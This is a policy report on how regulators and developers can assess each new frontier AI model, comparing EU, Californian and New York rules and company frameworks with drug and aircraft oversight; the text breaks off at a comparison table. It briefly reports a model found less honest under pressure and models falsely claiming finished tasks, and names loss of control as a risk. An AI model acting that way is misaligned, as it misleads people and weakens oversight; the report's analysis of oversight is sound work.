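# Assessing Each New Generation of Frontier AI Models: How Governments, Regulators and Firms Can Run a Standing Process

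## Background: new models, their assessors, and how drugs and aircraft are overseen

Frontier AI assessment means finding out what a new, highly capable AI model can do, how much harm it could cause, and whether the developer's precautions are good enough for it to be released. AI companies do most of this work, and government bodies and outside specialists do some of it. Laws in the European Union and California now require parts of it.

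A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so laws define the term by measurable criteria: the amount of computation used to train the model, the developer's revenue, or the model's tested ability.

Developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and announced the successor ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A government that sets up a new panel for each model may still be settling the panel's terms of reference when the next model arrives. The alternative is a standing process, a permanent procedure with set triggers, roles and deadlines.

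### How one generation follows another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a neural network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. In post-training, they refine the weights, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, or mathematics and coding answers that a computer confirms are correct. They then build a system around the model, adding a chat window, web access, filters and "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built on it and other models.

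A new generation can start at any of these stages. The developer may do a new pre-training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or train an existing model further. It may also leave the weights unchanged and give the model better tools or more computing time for each problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A regulator that monitors only very large training runs will therefore miss many of these gains.

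Assessors cannot assume that findings about one model hold for the next, because nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and the developer has to test the result to learn what else changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation reports both improvements and declines. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, abilities, limits and safeguards.) The new model did better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on an automated audit of bad behaviour, and was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and somewhat more likely to give an undesirable answer to a single harmful request.

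Judgements can also change for reasons that have little to do with the new model. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said that recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### Capability, safeguards and risk

Discussions of AI safety often confuse capability, safeguards and risk. Capability is what a model can do without safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using that capability for harm, or stop the model from causing harm unprompted. They include trained refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, given the safeguards and who has access to the model.

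The 5.1 generation shows the difference between capability and risk, because Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. That capability is the same in both products, but the risk differs. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has filters that block such work. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can get direct access to it. If Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to everyone, the risk would rise with no change in capability. The same would happen if someone stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without the external filters.

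A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, is only one input to a judgement of risk. Testers also need to know which version of a model they are testing. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to see what ordinary users will encounter. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. An assessor could infer very little about the underlying weights from a reassuring result on the filtered product.

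According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, standard tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than a test. But tests could understate a model's dangerous abilities if testers have less time or worse tools than a determined attacker.

### The four severe risks

Most assessments concentrate on four dangers. The first is that a model could give someone with modest training expert help with biological weapons, which assessors usually group with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The second is cyberattack, where a model could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The third is loss of control, where a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. The fourth is automated AI research, where models do the work of AI researchers. This could shorten the gap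 between generations and leave less time to check each one.

Official lists only partly match these four. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares six US state bills with international rules and company proposals. All six bills cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with minimal human control, and most also cover loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Neither the state bills nor the Code includes automated research, which comes from developers' own rules. Anthropic, for example, assesses it for each new model and rated the risk low for the 5.1 generation.

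The American bills define "severe" in rough numerical terms. CSIS found thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European definition is broader and includes violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure.

### The assessment cycle

Engineers in other fields have long managed risk in a fixed order. They plan, identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how serious it is, decide whether that is acceptable, and reduce it if it is not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists what remains unsolved at each stage. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a company following the Code sets acceptable levels of risk in advance, then repeatedly assesses and mitigates risk until the model falls within them.

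That covers the reasoning inside one assessment. A standing process also has to settle who acts, and when:

1. Lawmakers or regulators decide which models the process covers and what counts as a trigger, a change or date that obliges someone to assess again.
2. The developer tests the model under its safety framework, its published rules for judging severe risks and choosing safeguards.
3. The developer reports what it found, in a system card for the single model or in a risk report covering all of its models. It may also make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
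4. Someone outside the company tests the model before general release.
5. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards.
6. The developer and others watch what happens in use.
7. New evidence sends the assessors back to revise the assessment, and sometimes the tests and rules as well.

In practice the steps overlap. Outside testers often work on unfinished versions, and a developer may add a safeguard halfway through and test again.

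Risk planning normally begins with a product's intended use, but a general-purpose frontier model has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that assessors must therefore also consider foreseeable misuse, and that methods for anticipating it are immature. Most existing AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a system built for one narrow task.

### Who does the assessing

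Developers come first, because they have the model, the computing power and most of the evidence. Anthropic ran most of its 5.1 evaluations in-house. Other large American developers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

The federal testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Both bodies test models but are not regulators in the usual sense.

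The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *EU AI Act* (2025). The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their binding duties under the Act.

Congress has not legislated on frontier AI, but some American states have. California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 all require large developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Illinois also requires outside review, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

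The remaining assessors are independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or review a developer's risk assessment and have no financial stake in the developer. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested the 5.1 model for its ability to automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

### The comparison with older regulators

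People have proposed an "FDA for AI" since about 2017, named after the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines Americans can buy. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, sees an advantage in making companies prove their case before release, when a product is still easy to stop. It also warns of box-ticking and of regulators coming under the industry's influence. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics it quotes, call the idea a recipe for technological stagnation.

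By July 2026, after Washington had twice intervened to restrict or delay frontier models, the heads of the three leading companies had also published proposals, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Drug and aircraft regulation are the most useful of these comparisons for a standing process, because regulators in both fields examine one product after another and keep monitoring each one in use.

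#### Medicines

A company must apply to the FDA before it tests a drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to allow the trials or put them on hold. The FDA's *Step 3* describes three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests the drug on 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and as long as two years. Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years, and provides most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so six or seven in a hundred pass all three. If a drug passes, the company applies for marketing approval, which is permission to sell it. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, specialists review every part of the application over 6 to 10 months, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official decides. Once the drug is on sale, the agency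 begins post-market surveillance. It collects reports of harm from doctors, patients and manufacturers, searches health records for patterns, and can add warnings or take stronger measures.

The FDA acknowledges that nobody can know everything about a drug's safety when it is approved, and the same is true of an AI model. But the drug stays the same while the evidence comes in. The FDA's *Step 5* notes that a company generally needs approval before it changes the formulation, labelling or strength. An AI developer routinely retrains its model, adjusts filters and connects new tools, so harm reports from March may concern a version that is no longer in use in June. Users also find new uses for the model and new ways around its filters. However, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it within hours, which no drug company can do with pills that patients already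 have at home.

#### Aircraft

An aircraft maker starts by agreeing with the FAA on the rules that the design must meet. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The maker plans how to show that it complies with each rule, builds prototypes, and tests them on the ground and in flight under the agency's supervision. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate, its finding that the design meets safety standards. It issues a separate production certificate once the maker shows that it can build the same aircraft reliably. The FAA says a new type takes 5 to 9 years to certify and a modified one 3 to 5. The agency delegates some of the checking to qualified people inside the manufacturers. The type certificate has no fixed expiry date and lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it. Under eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures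 for Products and Articles*, the federal rules on certification, the holder must report listed failures, such as fires and engine failures, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in aircraft already flying, it issues an airworthiness directive to correct it.

Aviation rules define when a changed product becomes a new one. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from a special category for noise. A change so extensive that the design needs a substantially complete re-examination requires a new type certificate. These rules work because engineers know which properties keep an aircraft in the air. Nobody has a comparable list of properties for AI models. A little extra training might leave a model's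 hacking ability unchanged or raise it sharply, and the developer finds out which by testing.

Even in aviation, it is hard to decide whether a model is new or a modified version of an old one. The FAA treated the Boeing 737 MAX as a modified version of an older 737 and took about five years to certify it, finishing in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function new to the MAX responded to faulty sensor readings.

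The FAA also writes special conditions for aircraft design features that its existing rules don't cover, meant to give the same level of safety as those rules. Such features are the exception in aircraft, and the agency has an established safety standard to match. Frontier models often show unforeseen abilities in ordinary new releases, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus from which an assessor could take such a standard.

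## Choosing which models are covered and which changes require a new assessment

Laws and proposals use training compute, money or tested ability to decide which models are covered, and each measure misses some dangerous models. The rules on when to reassess a covered model also have gaps.

### Coverage by training compute

Regulators usually decide which models to cover by setting a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as a model "with systemic risk".

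California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore covered, although neither stage would reach the threshold alone. The law firm Cooley's comparison of the two statutes, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes New York's definition as nearly identical.

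Compute is useful as a test mainly because a developer knows the figure, at least roughly, before training starts. California has told its Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on advance notice and simplicity, and adequately on verification.

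But compute is only a proxy for danger, so a compute threshold can cover models that pose little danger and miss others that pose more. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would bind about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier.

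A dangerous model can also fall below a compute threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with far less computation. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature dropped that test in its March 2026 amendments. Compute thresholds also do not account for the tools and thinking time that a developer adds after training.

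The EU allows exceptions on both sides of its threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California and New York have no such power.

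### Coverage by money

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments.

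A revenue test is easy to check against company accounts, and it spares start-ups a burden that a large firm would barely notice. But revenue measures the size of a business rather than the danger of its models. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale could train an extremely dangerous model and still not count as large. The test also lags by up to a year. In the bill's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

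Counting spending closes part of that gap. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The well-funded laboratory with no sales would be covered if it spent enough each year. The revenue and spending test would also exclude many of the smaller companies that the Code's chairs worry about, without raising the compute threshold.

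New York tried a different spending test and dropped it. Its original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Under a fixed dollar threshold for computation, the same training run may drop out of coverage as cheaper chips reduce its cost.

### Coverage by measured ability

A third approach covers a model if tests show it is capable enough. The United States adopted a version of this for cyberattack capabilities in June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, and the government asks to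 see those models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement.

The benchmark measures capability directly, so a small distilled model could not escape coverage by being cheap to train. But it measures only cyber ability, so a model that was expert in biological weapons and mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Companies also cannot plan for a threshold they may not be allowed to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order gives no public definition of a covered model, and that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, leaving the final decision with the agencies. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a published test of attack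 skills would help attackers and let developers train to it. But that is a better reason to keep the test questions secret than to publish no criteria at all.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a broader version in which a standards body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks and update them regularly. Models that reached the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights were public. All other models would be exempt.

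If the body updates the thresholds by raising them as the best models improve, last year's models will drop out of coverage while remaining as dangerous as they were. The EU's definition has the same effect because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a fixed threshold makes more sense for weapons and cyberattacks, because a model that can help an amateur make a known pathogen can still do so after a better model appears.

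Ability tests also come late, because nobody can run one until the model exists, and by then the developer may be using it internally. A sensible system would combine the measures. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to give notice, and the model's ability should determine how thorough the assessment is. Money should affect only the amount of paperwork. Regulators should also have the power to designate any model these criteria miss.

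Someone has to keep revising the thresholds, wherever they are set. The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them. If a new model comes out every ten weeks, about five generations will appear between one annual recommendation and the next.

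### What should reopen an assessment

New models need assessing, but there is no agreed definition of "new." California requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but leaves each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer that wants to write fewer reports can choose a narrow definition. New York's regulator could limit this discretion by issuing rules, but Cooley notes that California's agency has no comparable rulemaking power.

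Anthropic's proposal is more exact. A developer would publish a new system card when it deployed a model for general access and, in any of the four severe risk areas, either of these was true:

- the model was materially more capable than any covered model it had deployed before; or
- it came with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier covered model of comparable or greater capability.

This test does not depend on version numbers. A point release would need a card if it were much better at hacking, and so would an unchanged model with looser filters. But the words "general access" leave a large gap, because a company that offered its strongest model only to selected customers would not need a card, even if it had thousands of such customers. The proposal also does not define "materially".

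The EU Code ties reassessment to the developer's earlier reasoning. Before release, a developer has to justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. It must reassess when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies, for instance through further post-training;
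- access to new tools, or more computing time for each problem;
- a material change in how people use the model or what systems they build it into;
- a serious incident or near miss, involving either this model or a similar one; and
- new evidence that the original tests were poor guides to real behaviour.

When the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still hold. The Code also defines a "model" to include versions with different tools or safeguards, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by arguing that the weights are unchanged.

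This is the best of the current trigger rules because it can cover changes that nobody thought to list, but it depends on the developer having written down its assumptions. If an assessment concluded that a model was safe partly because it could not browse the web, giving it a browser should clearly trigger a new assessment. If the assessment reported only test scores, there is no stated assumption to check the change against.

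The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. This rule protects thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own customers from being treated as providers. But it is a weak safety trigger, because someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute.

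#### Use inside the company

A developer's staff often use a model before anyone else can. They may have it write code, run experiments or help train its successor, with fewer safeguards than customers will get. A rule that requires assessment only on release misses this internal use. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation, and the New York State Senate used the same definition.

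Both states partly fill the gap by separately requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule, while in New York the developer and the regulator must agree on it. Because the duty covers "any" assessment, it doesn't specify how thorough the assessments must be.

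In the EU, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. It is debatable whether this includes a model that only does research for its developer. The Code handles this better because it commits developers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they set in advance based on time, training compute, stage of development or level of access. Poor results should lead to a deeper or full assessment.

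#### The passage of time

A fixed schedule is a crude trigger for reassessment, but it doesn't rely on anyone noticing or admitting a change. The Code requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. Anthropic proposes the same interval for a risk report covering all the models a company offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Anthropic would shorten the interval if progress accelerated.

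*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, from the German parliament's lobby register, objects that the draft Code's six-monthly reporting is not based on risk and would divert safety researchers into writing redundant documents. The final Code's exceptions partly address this. A developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as no riskier than a model already assessed. The exception for unchanged models is slightly too broad. If users have since found a new way around the filters, the assessment will reopen only if the developer itself judges that its earlier reasoning has failed.

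### Lighter treatment for similar models

Full assessments are expensive, and many releases are smaller or cheaper versions of a model that has already been tested. The Code lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The reference model must either have completed the full process, with its report submitted to the AI Office, or have gone on the market before the Code was published. The developer must know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The newer model must then meet three conditions for each risk. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the newer model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, allowing for a negligible margin of error and for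 small gains that add no material risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The developer of a model that qualifies does not need to use an outside evaluator, provide an update every six months, or publish a summary of its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

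In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this a broad clause, one of several that keep the Code focused on the frontier. The principle is sound because retesting a weaker copy is a poor use of evaluators' time. The clause's main weakness is that older models can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process. It also relies heavily on quick tests, and a model will score low on these if its developer barely tries to draw out its abilities.

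### Changed aircraft, drugs and medical devices

Aviation regulators start from the opposite presumption. Under 14 CFR 21.101, the changed-product rule, a manufacturer that alters a certified design must normally show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety rules in force when it applies for approval. It can rely on older rules if the FAA finds the change not significant, for areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new rules would be impractical or add little to safety. Boeing took this route with the 737 MAX.

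Under FAA rules, a design change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with all previous relevant design changes. The test of configuration and construction has no good equivalent in AI, but the test of assumptions applies to AI almost unchanged and closely resembles the EU Code's approach.

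The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug by how much harm they could do. Under 21 CFR 314.70, if a change has substantial potential to affect the drug's quality in ways that bear on safety or effectiveness, the company must file a supplement to its original application and wait for approval. A moderate change also requires a supplement, but the company can usually ship the product 30 days after filing, and sometimes at once, unless the agency objects. Minor changes go into an annual report. An AI regulator could copy these tiers, but the developer would have to test each change before anyone could assign it to a tier.

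In December 2022, Congress created a more flexible arrangement for medical devices that use AI, called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and the benefits and risks of each change. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Later changes within the plan need no new application.

Frontier developers could use such plans for routine work like updating filters, fixing known faults or retraining within fixed limits on ability. The plan would list the tests for each change and the scores that would put the change outside the plan. It could not cover a new generation of models, because a general model, unlike a device that reads X-rays, has no agreed measure of success.

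### Five changes to one model

Suppose a company with $2 billion in AI revenue trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, assesses it fully and releases it in January 2027. It then makes five changes:

1. In March it adjusts Heron's writing style. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities stay the same.
2. In April it adds a web browser and a tool for running code. The weights are unchanged, but Heron can now carry out attacks that it could previously only describe.
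3. In May it loosens the biology filter for all users.
4. In June it trains a version that is far better at hacking, which only its own staff use.
5. In August it releases that version to everyone.

The table applies each rule to these changes. The aircraft and device columns are analogies, since neither rule covers AI models of this kind.

| Change | EU Code | California and New York | Anthropic's system card test | Aircraft rule | FDA device rule |
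|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: style | No | No | No | No | No |
| April: new tools | Yes, before launch | Depends on the developer's definition | Yes, if materially more capable | Yes, assumptions no longer hold | Yes, unless an agreed plan covers it |
| May: weaker filter | Yes, before launch | Depends on the developer's definition | Yes | Yes, assumptions no longer hold | Yes |
| June: staff use only | Lighter tests, then a full assessment if results warrant it | No new public report, but a summary of any internal risk assessment | No, but the next risk report may cover it | Permission needed for test flights | Permission needed for risky patient trials |
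| August: general release | Yes, before launch | Yes, on any reasonable definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI rules lead to the same result for March and August but differ for the months between. In April and May the company changes what surrounds the model but not its weights. The state laws regulate "models", so the company could argue that it has not modified Heron. June may be the most dangerous month because a model that is strong at hacking is in use with lighter safeguards, yet no AI rule in the table clearly requires a full assessment then. Under the executive order, the company could ask the NSA for a designation while the June version was in development, but it would not have to.

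### Small changes that add up

A trigger that compares each update only with the version before it can let risk climb without ever requiring a new assessment. Suppose the risk from Heron's January version is 1, and the rule accepts any update that adds no more than 10 percent to the previous version's risk. The risk can reach 1.1 after one update, 1.21 after two, and 1.1^6, or 1.77, after six. All six updates comply with the rule, yet the risk can end up 77 percent higher than the level assessed in January. After twelve updates, it can be more than three times that level.

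Anthropic's test for system cards has this flaw. A model needs a card if it is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before, including last month's. A series of small gains might never trigger a card, although the six-monthly risk reports should cover the cumulative gain.

The remedy is to compare each update with a fixed baseline, the last version that went through a full assessment. If the rule requires a new assessment once risk is more than 25 percent above that baseline, Heron's first two updates don't need one, but the third does, because its risk is 1.33 times the baseline. Under the FDA's guidance on changes to cleared devices, manufacturers likewise compare each change with the version the agency most recently cleared, even if they have altered the product several times since. The EU Code appears to do the same for "similarly safe" models, since a newer model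 that skipped parts of the full process should not qualify as a reference for the next one.

Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe to within 10 percent, so the sums illustrate the problem but are too imprecise to use in the process itself. Poor measurement makes drift worse because each small rise in risk falls within the margin of error. Developers should therefore keep the baseline version and run the same tests on it and the new version.

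A fixed baseline doesn't limit risk by itself, either. If assessors approve Heron at 1.33 and make that the new baseline, three more updates will trigger another assessment at 1.77, the same 77 percent as before. The company would at least have reviewed the total twice. To stop the total going higher, the assessors also need a limit on acceptable risk, set beforehand and not moved each time a model passes.

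## The developer's own assessment of each new model

A developer that sets its risk limit before testing a model normally does so in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research group. The EU and several American states now require large developers to have a framework, but each company still chooses its own tests, thresholds and promises.

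### Who is responsible

Commitment 8 in the safety chapter of the EU Code divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs:

- Risk owners are the executives who run research and products. Their decisions create the risk, so they must manage it and respond when something goes wrong.
- A senior person in charge of support and monitoring, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks their work. This person should not also run the business that creates the risk.
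- A board committee, or a similar independent body, oversees the whole process.
- Someone responsible for assurance, such as a head of internal audit, tells the board whether the process works.

Under this division, an executive with a launch date to meet does not also decide whether the tests were good enough. Companies follow it only loosely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, monitors how the company carries out its policy but also approves decisions to train and release models, which is closer to ownership.

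### The steps of an assessment

The work starts with threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster, covering who would act, what help they would need, and what damage would follow. The risk owners are accountable for the list of threat models, although specialists in fields such as biology and computer security do most of the thinking. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so they may never test for a threat that nobody thought of.

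Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds based on threat models. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. The threshold for novel weapons is higher, since the model would have to do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

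Testers then measure how close the model comes to each threshold. They can run quick automated tests during training, when a bad result can still change what the company does next, and slower tests once the model is nearly complete. They also have to work hard at elicitation, which means bringing out the model's abilities by giving it good tools and many attempts. The risk owners are responsible for the testing, and whoever monitors them should check that the testers made a real effort.

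A developer's first tests often establish only that it can't rule out a capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) said that after a few days of tests on its forthcoming model Astra, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities. By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra had them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

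The company tests safeguards separately, by trying to get around the filters, trick the model into complying or break into the computers that hold the weights. The risk owners are responsible for the safeguards, but a different team should test them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's staff describe the safeguards in one report, which complements another on capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads both and judges the remaining risk.

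That judgement is the hardest step, because nobody has a reliable way to turn test scores into a probability of catastrophe. For example, if a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who sends a thousand will still get about ten through, and only an expert can guess whether ten answers are enough to build a weapon.

Before anyone signs the assessment, people who did not write it should look for faults in it. Anthropic asks staff for comments on weak methods and missing evidence, and passes these to the chief executive along with the report. It gives the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. These steps are useful, but staff comments on a colleague's draft are not an audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies'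 internal assurance has received much less attention than outside tests and published frameworks.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on reports and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. At both companies, the executives responsible for the risk normally also decide whether it is acceptable.

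Assurance is the least developed of the four jobs. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside groups work inside the company.

### System cards and risk reports

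The last step is publication. The developer releases a system card with each new model and, on a schedule, a risk report covering all its models.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat model, the company has to estimate the remaining risk, say whether the benefits justify it, and disclose noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026.

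Neither document is enough by itself. A system card may not cover what happens when thousands of copies of several models work inside the same company, and a risk report may be months out of date when a new model arrives. Anthropic's policy therefore also calls for an analysis of any model the company releases that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If the model is for internal use and poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

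That rule would partly close the gap for models that only staff use. But it might not apply to the version of Heron that was far better at hacking, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

In its system card for the 5.1 generation, Anthropic compared the new model's behaviour, such as its honesty under pressure, with that of earlier Claude models. For weapons, it instead measured the model against the fixed levels of ability in its thresholds. The fixed levels matter more for deciding on safeguards, because a model that is only slightly better than its predecessor can still cross one. Improving on the predecessor doesn't settle the overall judgement either. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk for this generation even though the new model had a better audit score.

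A comparison with an older model can also commit the company to further work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2026) promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Three frameworks compared

The table sets Anthropic's policy beside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

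| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
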